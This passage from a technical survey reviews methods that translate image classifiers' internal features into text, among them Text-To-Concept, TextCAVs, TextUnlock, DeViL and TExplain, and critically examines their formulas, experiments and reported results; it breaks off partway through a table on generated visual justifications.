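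CLIP's space introduces a further distortion. Its image vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions, which researchers call the modality gap. If m is the average image vector and d is what distinguishes one picture from the average, the picture's dot product with a phrase t is

(m + d) · t = m · t + d · t

The term m · t is the same for all pictures but differs between phrases. The gap therefore has little effect on comparisons of pictures on a single phrase, as in the ObjectNet test, but it can change which phrase ranks first for a given picture. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the gap by subtracting the average from both the image vectors and the concept vectors.

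Besides scoring phrases, their method erases concepts from the features to find the smallest sets that are enough to keep the classifier's answer, or whose removal changes it. For some pictures of ships, keeping "harbour" alone was enough. This directly tests how concepts affect the decision, although the erased directions still come from CLIP.

Two other papers build on the same map. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses it to formally check rules such as "whenever the answer is 'waterbird', 'on water' scores higher than 'in a forest'". The map and the head are both linear, so a solver can search a whole region of feature space for a counterexample instead of testing individual pictures. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) introduces TEXTER, described in a later section, which applies the map to features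 selected for their effect on the decision.

### TextCAVs: from text to the classifier's features

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) maps in the opposite direction, from CLIP's space into the classifier's feature space. It uses a phrase's mapped CLIP vector as a CAV, so it needs no example images of the concept.

Their method trains two linear maps, A from the classifier to CLIP and B from CLIP to the classifier. For pictures, both models' features are available, so the maps can learn from the reconstruction error:

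|B(e(x)) − f(x)|² + |A(f(x)) − e(x)|²

A sentence has no features in the classifier, so there is nothing to compare B's output with. The researchers therefore add a cycle loss, which requires that a vector return to its starting point after passing through both maps. For a sentence with CLIP vector t, this term is

|A(B(t)) − t|

and there are similar terms for pictures. The CAV is v = B(t). If the features come from just before the head, the sensitivity of class c to the phrase is

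S = w(c) · v

This formula uses no images, so once the maps exist, a user can test a new phrase by encoding it and computing one dot product. If B adds a constant vector, that vector shifts a class's sensitivity to every phrase by the same amount, so the ranking of the phrases is more trustworthy than the sign of any one sensitivity.

Mapping text into the classifier's space instead can avoid the mistake with the boat. If CLIP keeps water and boats in separate entries, the regression predicts the classifier's water feature from CLIP's water entry and gives the boat entry a weight of 0. The "waterbird" logit then doesn't respond to boats. But CLIP's real vectors don't separate concepts this neatly, and Moayeri and colleagues found that this direction worked less well than mapping the classifier's features into CLIP's space.

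On a standard ImageNet classifier, the phrases with the highest sensitivities were plausible, but many were names of similar things. The phrases for "albatross" included "gannet" and "seagull", and those for "cellphone" included "mp3 player". Such names confirm that the map works, but don't show which properties of an albatross the classifier uses.

The method is more informative when there is something unexpected to find. In a 2024 competition, participants looked for faults implanted in ImageNet classifiers. TextCAVs came third, and its developers used it to identify all four secret faults. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), they ranked phrases by the difference in sensitivity between the tampered classifier and an ordinary one. Many users won't have a clean version of their classifier to compare against.

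### TextCAVs on chest X-rays

Nicolson and colleagues also tested the method on chest X-rays. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise four conditions and normal findings, and replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a similar model for medical images. They used 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports as the phrases.

They then planted a spurious cue. From the training set of a second network, they removed every patient who had atelectasis, a collapsed lung, but no support device such as a tube or pacemaker. In the remaining data, every patient with atelectasis also had a device. For each network, the researchers read the 50 sentences to which "atelectasis" was most sensitive:

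| Result for atelectasis | Standard network | Biased network |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on the ordinary test set | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Sentences related to atelectasis | 56% | 4% |
| Sentences about support devices | 26% | 88% |

On a test set with the same bias, the second network's AUC for atelectasis was 0.81. Testing only on similar data would have made it look better than the standard network, but the sentences made the problem obvious. For the other classes, the share of relevant sentences changed by at most ten percentage points, which suggests that the method responded to the planted cue rather than to a general difference between the networks.

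The 26% for the standard network is harder to interpret. Nicolson and colleagues name three possible causes of unexpected sentences: the network may rely on devices, the map may be inaccurate, or the gradients may be noisy. Noisy gradients seem unlikely here, because the gradient of a linear head is its weight vector. Reliance on devices would be an important discovery about the network, while an inaccurate map would be an error in the explanation, and the list of sentences doesn't show which is the cause. The method is therefore better for suggesting what to check than for proving that a network uses a cue.

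### The objection that such maps describe CLIP

Sammani and colleagues object that Text-To-Concept "amounts to interpreting the CLIP model itself". The map learns to reproduce CLIP's image vectors, so it matches pictures to words the way CLIP does. CLIP has its own biases, such as a tendency to classify an object by the words written on it, and they warn that this tendency could carry over to the description of another network. They also point out that the map's training doesn't use the classifier's output, so it doesn't encourage the map to preserve the classifier's decisions.

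The objection is partly right. CLIP determines which words go with the mapped features, and the boat example shows that the map can fill gaps in the classifier's features with associations from the training pictures. But the map receives only the classifier's features, so it can't recover information they lack. If Text-To-Concept only described CLIP, a ResNet's mapped features should work about as well as CLIP's for recognizing digits. Instead they did far worse, even though CLIP itself did poorly.

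### TextUnlock: using only the names of the classes

Sammani and colleagues avoid CLIP by using class names, the only link to language that every classifier already has. Their method, TextUnlock, maps the classifier's features into the space of a text encoder trained only on sentences. An earlier method by Sammani and Deligiannis, described in a later section, also relies on class names.

The classifier and the text encoder both stay frozen. For each training picture, the method works as follows:

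1. The classifier computes its usual probabilities o₁ … o_K for the K classes.
2. The text encoder turns each class name into a vector uᵢ, using a sentence such as "an image of a goldfish". The encoder in the main experiments, MiniLM, produces vectors with 384 entries.
3. A small multilayer network (MLP) turns the classifier's features into a vector p of the same length.
4. The cosine similarities sᵢ = cos(p, uᵢ) serve as new logits.
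5. Training changes the MLP so that the new logits reproduce the classifier's own probabilities.

The loss for one picture is

L = −Σᵢ oᵢ log [ exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) ]

The targets are the classifier's probabilities instead of the true labels, because the aim is to describe the classifier, including its mistakes. If the classifier gives a picture of a wolf a 70% chance of being a husky, the MLP should learn to place that picture near "husky".

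Across 40 ImageNet classifiers, accuracy fell by only about 0.2 percentage points on average. The new version of a classifier may still give different answers from the original, since two classifiers with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

The loss as printed also can't reproduce the probabilities themselves. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, and the published pseudocode has no scaling factor like CLIP's k. With 1,000 classes, the highest possible probability is then

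e / (e + 999/e) ≈ 0.7%

while a classifier often gives its preferred class more than 50%. If the experiments used this version, the MLP could learn which classes rank highest but not how confident the classifier is.

An MLP is more flexible than the linear map of Text-To-Concept. Sammani and colleagues needed this flexibility, since their smallest network reached 72.5% on a ResNet-50, compared with 75.8% for their best. But with an MLP, a phrase no longer corresponds to one fixed direction in the classifier's features.

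### A bottleneck without further training

After training, a picture's vector p and any word's vector lie in the same space, so their similarity can serve as a concept score. Sammani and colleagues use the 20,000 most common English words as concepts. They remove words that appear in class names, along with synonyms of those names and broader terms, such as "fish" for a shark.

A concept bottleneck also needs weights that connect concepts to classes. Other methods learn them, but here both the concepts and the class names are text, so the similarity between word j and class name i can serve as the weight. With word vectors cⱼ, the score of class i is

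score(i) = Σⱼ (p · cⱼ) × (cⱼ · uᵢ)

Each term is one word's contribution. The formula resembles that of EZPC from the previous section, but EZPC learns its directions. If the word vectors form the rows of a matrix C and the class vectors the rows of a matrix U, all the scores together are

scores = (p Cᵀ)(C Uᵀ) = p (CᵀC) Uᵀ

CᵀC is the Gram matrix of the concepts. Without it, the formula would be p Uᵀ, which is the TextUnlock classifier. The bottleneck therefore only adds this matrix, and users can replace the word list at any time without retraining.

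The Gram matrix depends on which words are in the list. Suppose that in a two-dimensional space, "waterbird" is (1, 0), "landbird" is (0, 1) and a picture is (0.6, 0.8). With the words "lake" at (1, 0) and "forest" at (0, 1), the Gram matrix leaves the scores unchanged, and "landbird" scores higher than "waterbird", 0.8 to 0.6. Adding "pond", also at (1, 0), doubles the "waterbird" score to 1.2 and changes the answer to "waterbird", even though the picture and the classifier are the same.

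With the full word list, the effect on accuracy is small:

| Classifier | Original | TextUnlock | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.8% | 73.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 80.7% | 79.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87.5% | 87.3% | 86.4% |

The best CLIP-based bottlenecks in the comparison reached 72.9% with CLIP's ResNet-50 and 79.5% with its ViT-B/16. TextUnlock thus achieves similar results with encoders of the same type, and its advantage with newer encoders comes largely from the encoders.

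The accuracy is weak evidence that the words fit. By the formula, 20,000 random directions in a space with 384 dimensions would give a Gram matrix close to 52 times the identity matrix. Multiplying every score by 52 doesn't change the predictions, so meaningless words would reproduce the TextUnlock classifier almost perfectly, and probably better than real words do. Schmalwasser and colleagues found the same problem in other bottlenecks.

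### What the interventions show

Sammani and colleagues also tested the bottleneck by changing its concept scores. For each of ten ImageNet classes, a language model named five concepts, such as "white", "round" and "dimples" for a golf ball. Setting the scores of the correct class's concepts to zero lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points (from 96.8% to 76.0% for a ResNet-50). The concepts clearly matter to the bottleneck, but they may not matter to the original classifier, because the bottleneck's weights come from the text encoder.

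In another test, the bottleneck classified birds in 140 ImageNet pictures as waterbirds or landbirds, using a list of words for birds and landscapes. Accuracy was only 53% to 54%. Reducing the scores of all non-bird concepts to a tenth raised it by 4 to 6 points, while removing the bird concepts lowered it by 9 to 13 points. Sammani and colleagues conclude that reducing the other scores corrected a bias towards the background.

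This is weak evidence because the improvement is six to nine pictures and the starting accuracy is close to the 50% that guessing would give. The bias may also come from the text encoder. The word "water" probably has a large weight for "waterbird" because the two are similar as text, and it would have that weight even if the classifier ignored backgrounds.

The same doubt applies to an example that Sammani and colleagues present as a success. For a picture of a dumbbell, the top concept was an arm lifting at the side. The classifier may have learned to associate dumbbells with arms, since many training pictures of dumbbells include an arm, and Kim and colleagues had found with TCAV that arms mattered for this class. But a text encoder could also connect dumbbells with lifting arms because people write about them together. Testing the method on pictures of dumbbells lying on the floor would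 help distinguish the two explanations.

### Whether 1,000 class names can fix the meaning of 20,000 words

TextUnlock's training involves only the 1,000 class names, yet the bottleneck assigns scores to 20,000 other words. Some algebra shows where those scores come from. The text vectors have 384 entries, so 1,000 class names are almost certainly varied enough to build any other word's vector as a weighted sum:

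c = Σᵢ aᵢ uᵢ

The word's score for a picture is then

p · c = Σᵢ aᵢ (p · uᵢ) = Σᵢ aᵢ sᵢ

Every word's score is therefore a fixed combination of the picture's class scores, and the amounts aᵢ come entirely from the text encoder. This means the scores for the 1,000 class names determine the scores for all 20,000 words. For example, "fins" might score highly when "goldfish" and several sharks do.

The scores are also more closely tied to the decision than Text-To-Concept's. If the MLP reproduces the classifier's output well, a feature that affects no class score, such as the branches, can't affect any word either. But two pictures with the same class scores get the same words, even if the classifier recognised a goldfish by its scales in one and by the water in the other. The words can therefore show which classes the classifier associates with a picture, but not always which properties led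 to those associations.

The text encoder's associations can also be wrong. For the bird "drake", the top concepts included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the encoder associates the word mainly with the musician. For the parrot "African grey", they included "Tanzania" and "purple". Sammani and colleagues report that these words contributed only about 0.01% of the total score, that the problem is much smaller with a concept list made for ImageNet, and that CLIP-based bottlenecks share it. Readers can easily spot an absurd association but may miss a plausible wrong one, such as "water" for a waterbird.

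Moayeri and colleagues had already tested a similar idea by training their linear map to classify ImageNet pictures using CLIP's vectors for the class names, rather than to reproduce CLIP's image vectors. This version was about 5% better than the original map on tasks related to ImageNet, but about 11% worse on unrelated ones such as textures, shapes and hair colour. They suggest that training on class names discards information irrelevant to those classes. TextUnlock differs in several ways, including its text encoder and its use of the classifier's probabilities, but the result is a good reason to expect weaker scores for words far from the class names.

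Some evidence suggests that the text reflects the individual classifier. Sammani and colleagues had a small language model write captions that matched each classifier's mapped features. For one picture of a dog with vegetables, the caption from one classifier mentioned both, the caption from another mentioned only the vegetables, and the caption from a third mentioned only the dog. All three used the same text encoder and language model, so the differences must come from the classifiers or from the MLPs trained on them.

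### Text for the inner parts of a transformer

The methods so far describe a network's final features. In *Interpreting and Controlling Vision Foundation Models via Text Explanations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) look for text that matches the patch vectors, or tokens, inside a vision transformer. In every layer, attention mixes information between tokens, then other operations process each token separately.

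Only the network's final output lies in a space shared with text. To bring an inner token there, Chen and colleagues switch off the mixing from that layer onwards. With V for the part of the attention step that acts on a single token, and leaving out a rescaling step, each remaining layer computes

h′ = h + V(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The token passes through the rest of the network without receiving information from its neighbours, and the researchers then look up the phrase closest to the result. The method requires no training, but it needs a model like CLIP, whose output can already be compared with text. An ordinary classifier would also need an alignment map.

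To check the phrases, the researchers hid the object that a token's phrase named. The phrase's rank then changed by 40% to 120% more than when they hid random areas of the same size. They also printed the word "ocean" on 100 satellite pictures of forests, which led CLIP to classify 99 of them as ocean. After they blanked the tokens whose closest phrases referred to words or text, CLIP classified 98 as forest. Blanking the same number of random tokens corrected only 17.

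On a similar test with ImageNet pictures, Chen and colleagues report an improvement of 35.2 percentage points, far more than MILAN achieved. The comparison is unfair because the MILAN test used a weaker classifier that was deliberately trained on pictures with class names printed on them.

In another experiment, they replaced the tokens for cars in pictures of highways with tokens for planes from pictures of airports. With a little random noise added to the layers, CLIP then classified 95% of the pictures as airports, compared with 18% when they replaced randomly chosen tokens. This is strong evidence that the phrases identify tokens that affect the answer. But the phrases may not describe everything in those tokens, because by the later layers attention has mixed in information from the rest of the picture. A token labelled "plane" may also contain information about the runway.

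## Training a translator from features to a language model

Most of the methods so far compare a classifier's features with existing words or phrases. A translator instead turns the features into inputs for a language model, which writes a description. This requires no list of concepts, so the description can mention things that nobody thought to test. When Taghanaki and colleagues applied their translator-based method, TExplain, to a classifier's features for pictures of fish, "man" was one of the prominent words. They suspect that the dataset contains many photographs of fishermen showing their catch. A list of concepts for "fish" would more likely have included fins and scales than "man".

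Frozen, the 2021 system described in the first section, trained its image encoder to produce vectors that a language model could use. Training an existing classifier this way would change the network we want to explain. The classifier's weights are therefore kept fixed while the translator is trained, and usually the language model's are too.

### How captions train a translator

The usual design comes from captioning. Mokady, Hertz and Bermano (2021), in *ClipCap*, connected CLIP's image encoder to the language model GPT-2. CLIP produces one vector f(x) for a picture, and a translator t turns it into ten vectors of the length that GPT-2 uses for tokens:

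i₁, …, i₁₀ = t(f(x))

These vectors go in front of the caption. As in Frozen, the loss is high when the language model assigns a low probability to the next word of the real caption. The training signal passes back through GPT-2, even if GPT-2's weights stay fixed, and adjusts the translator instead of the image encoder.

For the invented classifier, a linear translator with a single output vector would compute

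i₁ = shape × a + water × b + branches × c

where a, b and c are vectors that training chooses. If the captions of pictures with a high water feature often contain "lake", training moves b in a direction that makes GPT-2 more likely to write "lake". The captions thus supply a name for the feature.

If 30% of the captions for images with a high water feature also mention a boat, the loss is lowest when GPT-2 mentions a boat with 30% probability for those images. Like a linear map into CLIP's space, a well-trained translator can therefore mention objects that the classifier doesn't detect.

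### What caption scores measure

Researchers often judge translators by the quality of their captions. A common score, CIDEr, compares the words and short phrases in a generated caption with those in captions that people wrote for the same picture. It is proportional to the average of

cos(phrase weights in the generated caption, phrase weights in a human caption)

over the human captions and over phrases of one to four words. A phrase has a high weight if it is rare in the captions of other pictures, so "duck" counts for more than "in the". The score isn't a percentage and depends on the dataset. On Conceptual Captions, about three million pictures with texts from the web, the best system that *DeViL* lists scored 104.4. Other common scores, such as BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, also count matching words or phrases.

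All these scores measure how well a caption describes the picture. If a classifier doesn't detect boats, a faithful description of its features leaves out the red boat behind the duck and may score lower. A low score can also mean that the translator missed information in the features. The scores are most useful for comparing encoders that share the same kind of translator and the same language model.

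Mokady and colleagues compared two kinds of translator, with and without further training of GPT-2:

| Translator | GPT-2 | CIDEr on Conceptual Captions | CIDEr on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Trained | 87.3 | 108.4 |
| Transformer | Frozen | 71.8 | 113.1 |
| MLP | Frozen | not reported | 92.4 |

On COCO, which contains photographs of everyday scenes with captions in a uniform style, a transformer translator with GPT-2 frozen did better than either version with GPT-2 trained. Training GPT-2 helped on the web captions, which are more varied.

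The researchers also looked up the word whose vector was closest to each of the ten translated vectors. When they also trained GPT-2, the words often fitted the picture. When they kept GPT-2 frozen, the words were unreadable and many of the vectors were nearly the same for every picture, because the translator also had to make GPT-2 write captions. A user therefore can't read a translator's output directly.

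Some errors came from the training captions. For a picture of a bedroom, the version with a trained GPT-2 wrote "The property is on the market for £ 1", because many bedrooms in the training data appear in property adverts. Other errors came from the encoder. One caption left out a bicycle next to a train, which Mokady and colleagues attribute to CLIP's failure to detect the bicycle. This omission is a fault in a caption, but it would be correct in a description of CLIP's features.

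### How much language the encoder needs

*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022) reduced the translator to one linear layer between a frozen image encoder and the frozen language model GPT-J. The method, called LiMBeR, tests how usable the encoder's features already are to the language model, since a linear layer can only recombine them. The researchers compared encoders trained with different amounts of language. They also counted how often captions of animal photographs named the right animal. CIDEr-D is a variant of CIDEr that is harder to inflate by repeating words.

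| Encoder | Training | CIDEr-D on COCO | Right animal named |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures with texts | 54.9 | 59% |
| NFRN50 | Pictures with class labels | 36.2 | 43% |
| BEIT | Pictures alone | 22.3 | 13% |
| Random baseline | None | about 5 | 0.4% |

The second row is the most relevant to explaining classifiers, because NFRN50 had learned only from class labels. A linear layer was still enough for GPT-J to name the right animal in 43% of cases. Fine-tuning BEIT on classification raised its CIDEr-D score from 22.3 to 51.0, close to CLIP's. Learning class labels therefore makes features much easier to put into words, probably because labels group pictures the way nouns do.

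*LatentLens* (2026) looked for text that matched the vectors representing pictures inside 15 vision-language models. Another model judged 68% of the vectors interpretable on average, and vectors from DINOv2, an encoder trained without any language, also scored highly. BEIT's poor result therefore doesn't mean that an encoder has to learn from language. Its features may have been difficult to translate for reasons specific to its training.

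### DeViL: descriptions of layers and locations

Captions describe whole pictures, but someone studying a network may want to know what it represents at one place in one layer. *DeViL* trains a translator for this purpose from ordinary captions. Write g_l(x)ᵣₛ for the features that layer l computes at row r and column s. During training, the method averages them over a set M of locations:

pooled_l = (1/|M|) Σ_(r,s)∈M g_l(x)ᵣₛ

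This gives one vector per layer. A linear map brings the vectors to the same length, and an added code marks each vector's position in the sequence. The translator, a 12-layer transformer, receives these vectors together with ten learned prefix vectors. It passes the transformed prefix vectors to OPT-125M, a frozen language model with 125 million parameters. Training uses the same loss as ClipCap and updates only the translator and its input layers.

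The averages cause a mismatch between training and use. Suppose the picture of the duck has four locations, one showing the duck and three showing only water. The average features are (0.25, 0.75, 0), while those at the duck's location are (1, 0, 0). A translator trained only on averages may never have received a vector like the second. The researchers therefore leave out locations and whole layers at random during training, each with 50% probability, so the translator sometimes receives a single layer averaged over only some of its locations.

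They tested the effect on Conceptual Captions, using CLIP's vision transformer as the encoder:

| Left out during training | CIDEr, all layers | CIDEr, last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.6 | 4.7 |
| Layers | 83.3 | 73.7 |
| Layers and locations | 86.3 | 75.9 |

Without this step, the text for a single layer had almost nothing in common with the human captions. A frozen language model can write fluent sentences from inputs it can't interpret, so a reader might not notice the failure. The test used averages over locations, so it is weaker evidence for the descriptions of single locations.

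The translator also worked for an ordinary classifier. Its captions scored 65.7 on CIDEr with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, compared with 78.4 with CLIP's ResNet-50 and 86.3 with CLIP's vision transformer. ClipCap had scored 71.8 with a CLIP vision transformer and a frozen GPT-2. When DeViL also used GPT-2 and matched ClipCap's translator design, its score fell from 86.3 to 76.6, which left about a third of its lead over ClipCap. The rest of the lead came from the newer language model and the larger translator.

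As expected, descriptions became more specific at later layers. For a picture of a zebra, the features of CLIP's ResNet-50 were described as "pattern" at layer 21, "animal" at layer 39 and "zebra" at layer 49. Across the dataset, the number of different words rose from 3,374 at layer 21 to 5,228 at layer 49. The researchers also compared descriptions of the central location with crops of different sizes from the middle of the picture. Descriptions of layer 21 best matched crops of 64 by 64 pixels, while those of layer 49 best matched the whole picture. CIDEr also rose from 34.6 to 71.2 across the layers, so the text for early layers may be simpler partly because their features were harder to translate.

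When its translator was trained on MILANNOTATIONS, DeViL described neurons slightly better than MILAN, with a BERTScore of 0.382 against 0.362. ClipCap, trained on the same data, reached 0.381, so the advantage doesn't depend on DeViL's design. However, DeViL beat ClipCap more clearly on CIDEr, 33.7 to 25.1.

DeViL can also draw a heat map for any word by computing how probable the features at each location make that word. The researchers compared these maps with Grad-CAM's by deleting pixels in order of importance, which should lower the class probability quickly, and by inserting them, which should raise it quickly. In the last layer, Grad-CAM did better on both tests, scoring 0.342 to DeViL's 0.466 for deletion (lower is better) and 0.763 to 0.697 for insertion (higher is better). DeViL did better only on insertion at layer 21. Grad-CAM's advantage is to be expected, because it measures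 each feature map's effect on the class, while DeViL's maps only show where the features match a word.

The maps revealed differences between networks. In a picture containing the word "pizza", CLIP's encoders responded to the writing, but the ImageNet ResNet-50 did not. The translator can miss what a network has learned, however. When choosing among the ImageNet classes, CLIP's ResNet-50 gave "American Staffordshire Terrier" a probability of 44% for one picture, yet DeViL couldn't locate that breed and recognised only "dog". The researchers suspect that the breed is too rare in the training captions.

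### TExplain: counting words in 1,000 sentences

DeViL writes one sentence by always choosing the most probable next word. Taghanaki and colleagues' method, TExplain, instead samples many sentences from the same features and counts their words. The method flattens the classifier's table of features, described in the first section, into a single vector Z of 443,136 numbers, and the translator computes

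Z_mapped = t(Z)

which the decoder of a frozen BERT language model receives as its input. The translator is an MLP with three layers and no non-linear steps between them, so after training it amounts to one linear map plus a constant.

The researchers trained the translator with the same kind of loss as ClipCap, on 14 million pairs of pictures and texts. They trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on everything except COCO, then for five more on COCO. To describe a picture, they sample 1,000 sentences of 20 to 30 words. At each step, the model draws from the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If "lake" has a probability of 0.6, "sea" 0.2, "river" 0.16 and "boat" 0.03, it draws from the first three. The researchers then discard infrequent words and show the rest in a word cloud, with more frequent words larger. For a whole class, they pool the sentences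 from all its pictures.

Taghanaki and colleagues argue that counting reduces invented details, because the frequent words appear in most of the sentences. Counting reduces the effect of chance, but not of regular associations. If the language model has a 30% chance of mentioning a boat whenever the water feature is high, about 300 of the 1,000 sentences will mention one. The minimum length may make this worse. COCO's captions are usually about ten words long, so a model that has to write at least 20 will probably add details.

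### Whether TExplain's words come from the features

*Learned Visual Features to Textual Explanations* (2023), an early version of the paper, reports the most direct test. The researchers trained an encoder on pictures of cats and dogs, with red apples added to every cat picture. When tested on pictures of both animals with apples, TExplain listed "apple" for the cats but not for the dogs. An ordinary captioner could have mentioned apples in both cases, so the result suggests that TExplain's words depend on what the encoder learned.

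The result for dogs is also a little surprising, because an encoder that uses apples as a sign of a cat has to detect them in any picture, including pictures of dogs. Perhaps it learned to register apples only together with cats, or the words for dogs displaced "apple" from the list. A second encoder, trained on cats without apples, would have shown whether the word came from the altered training.

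Another test used the Background Challenge, a dataset in which part of the background covers the main object. An ImageNet classifier gave some of these pictures the same label as the originals, which suggests that it relied on the surroundings. The words fitted this explanation, including "smoke", "train" and "track" for a steam locomotive, and "tree" and "branch" for birds. However, the researchers chose pictures whose label hadn't changed. They didn't check whether the words differed when hiding the object changed the label, so the examples don't show that the words predict what a classifier relies on.

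People also counted how many of the ten most frequent words matched the picture and judged whether the top word was relevant to the classifier's answer. Their ratings were usually favorable, which shows that the text is sensible, but an ordinary captioner would also be rated favorably.

In a third test, Taghanaki and colleagues applied TExplain to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stable Diffusion represents each picture as a compressed list of numbers just before producing it. They translated these numbers into text and compared the text with BLIP's captions of the finished pictures. Over 26 categories, the BERT sentence vectors of the two texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.845. The texts also had a ROUGE score of 40.4 and a METEOR score of 39.0.

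This shows that the method can recover the main contents of a picture from an internal vector. But BERT often gives unrelated sentences similar vectors too, and the researchers don't report the similarity between texts from different categories, which readers would need to interpret the 0.845. The test is also easier than explaining a classifier, because the generator's vector must contain nearly everything in the picture, while a classifier can discard whatever it doesn't need. Taghanaki and colleagues recommend further checks that the language model's biases don't shape the explanation, a problem covered in a later section.

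### Repairing a classifier on Waterbirds

On Waterbirds, "water" appeared more often than "bird" in the text for training pictures of waterbirds. In the test set, the two words were closer in frequency, and words such as "grass" and "tree" also appeared. These differences exist in the pictures themselves, so an ordinary captioner would probably have found them too.

The researchers then used the words to improve a classifier. They selected the training pictures for which the most frequent word was something other than "bird", used Grad-CAM to find and mask the irrelevant area, and trained the classifier further on the masked pictures alone. They compared this with masking at random and with MaskTune, an earlier method that masks every training picture using heat maps, without words. The results are averages over three runs:

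| Method | Pictures masked | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 89.8 ± 8.1% | 96.3% |
| Random masking | 100% | 91.7 ± 2.5% | 96.6% |
| MaskTune | 100% | 95.2 ± 5.3% | 97.1% |
| TExplain | 26% | 95.6 ± 2.6% | 97.4% |

The paper's text gives the share of masked pictures as 29% instead of 26%. TExplain is 0.4 percentage points more accurate than MaskTune on the worst group. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the uncertainty of that difference is about 3.4 points, so the two methods are indistinguishable in accuracy. The main benefit of the words was that the researchers had to mask only about a quarter of the pictures.

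The early version of the paper reports a larger improvement from a weaker starting point. Worst-group accuracy rose from 78.0% to 88.2%, compared with 82.3% when the researchers masked the same number of pictures at random. Accuracy rose in all three runs, by 15.6, 9.7 and 5.1 points, so the masking probably helped, but three runs are too few to estimate how much.

### What the translator learns

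Newer studies of vision-language models help explain what a translator does. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, varied the first stage of LLaVA's training, in which only the translator learns. Between 10% and 20% of the usual 558,000 pairs gave most of the benefit. They then replaced this stage with a formula, called PORTAL, that needs no captions at all:

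W = V_t × diag(σ_t / σ_s) × V_sᵀ

b = μ_t − W μ_s

Here V_s contains the directions in which the image features vary most, V_t the directions in which the language model's token vectors vary most, σ the amount of variation along each direction, and μ the averages. The map pairs the directions in order of variation, the first image direction with the first token direction, the second with the second, and so on. Because the pairing depends only on this order, nothing in the formula links a picture of water to the word "water".

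Gröger and colleagues then trained the translator and the language model together on 665,000 further examples, keeping the image encoder frozen. Across seven combinations of encoder and language model, the versions that started from PORTAL reached 96% to 106% of the standard version's average score. Those that started from random translators reached 82% to 100%. The models must therefore have learned most of the link between pictures and words during this further training.

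When the language model is frozen, the translator alone has to learn the link between the classifier's features and the language model. This helps explain a classifier, because researchers can study the link in one small network and keep that network linear. But the translator's individual weights may have no fixed meaning. Gröger and colleagues trained two translators on the same captions from different random starting points. Each had a CIDEr score of about 80, but averaging their weights produced a translator that scored 0.7.

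In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) repeated LiMBeR's design with newer models. They connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma 2 language model through a linear layer and applied sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Gemma's text vectors. If a picture's vectors resemble those of text, these autoencoders should rebuild them from a few entries. The rebuilding worked well only from around layer 18 of 26, which is also about where the descriptions of the most active entries began to match the picture.

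Lee and colleagues tested whether the language model recognises objects itself in its middle layers, using their system built on GLM-5.2. A linear classifier given only the translator's output separated objects from background with an AUC of 0.96, and the language model's 78 layers added at most 0.03. The information is therefore already in the translator's output, and the language model gradually converts it into the form it uses for words. However, separating objects from background is a coarse test, and finer distinctions may depend more on the language model.

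### Asking about one direction at a time

A description of a picture mixes everything the features contain. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, isolate one direction instead. They give a vision-language model an empty image, activate a single entry of a sparse autoencoder in its image encoder, and ask the language model what the image shows. In the invented classifier, this would mean setting the features to (0, 1, 0) and asking for a description, which should be about water.

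The images that most activate an entry often share more than one property, so the entry is hard to name from them. Activating the entry on an empty image avoids that problem, but it produces features that may not occur in any real picture. Larger language models gave better explanations, and combining the empty-image method with the activating images gave the best results. To use the method on an ordinary classifier, one would first have to train a translator.

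*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) treats the language model itself as a classifier. Given the image vectors V and a question π, the language model computes a final vector h, and the probability of the next token k is

p(k | V, π) = exp(u_k · h) / Σⱼ exp(u_j · h)

where u_k is the vector for token k. If the question is whether the picture shows water, the possible answers "yes" and "no" act as two classes. The researchers then approximate the language model with a linear function of the image vectors, so that each question defines a direction.

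This could connect a translator to the concept activation vectors described earlier. Suppose that a linear translator turns the classifier's features into one image vector W f(x), and that a question defines the direction q. Then

q · (W f(x)) = (Wᵀ q) · f(x)

so Wᵀ q is a direction in the classifier's own feature space that stands for the question. Its dot product with w(c) would measure how strongly the logit of class c responds to that direction, which a written description of the features can't show.

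## Generating sentences that justify a prediction

A translator describes the features, but someone who asks why a classifier chose "waterbird" expects a reason. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues built an early model that writes such reasons in *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), and they distinguished two kinds. An introspective explanation reports how the network reached its answer, for example that a certain filter was highly active. A justification names visible evidence that agrees with the answer, such as a bird's red eyes. They chose justifications because they thought these were more useful to people who don't know how the network works. Later papers present similar sentences as accounts of the model's own reasoning, which is a much stronger claim.

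### Rewarding sentences that single out the class

Hendricks and colleagues wanted a justification to be true of the picture and specific to the class. A white neck and a black back fit both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross, so a justification for "western grebe" needs a feature such as the red eye, which the albatross lacks. A general definition of a woodpecker species may not be true of the picture, because it may mention a red spot that the pictured bird lacks.

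Their model receives the features of a bird classifier together with the predicted class, and a recurrent network, an older kind of language model, writes the sentence. The training data are the CUB bird photographs, with five sentences per picture. The loss has two parts:

loss = −log p(human sentence | picture, class) − λ × average of R(s)

The first part of training rewards the model for producing the words that people wrote. In the second, the model writes a sentence s, and a separate text classifier predicts the species from that sentence alone. The reward R(s) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct species. Choosing words is a random step with no gradient, so the researchers used a reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of each sampled sentence in proportion to its reward. A sentence with a reward of 0.6 gets twelve times the weight of one with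 a reward of 0.05.

They compared the full model with one that received only the picture and one that received only the class:

| Model | CIDEr | Rank of the correct species (of 200) | Bird watchers' rank (of 5) |
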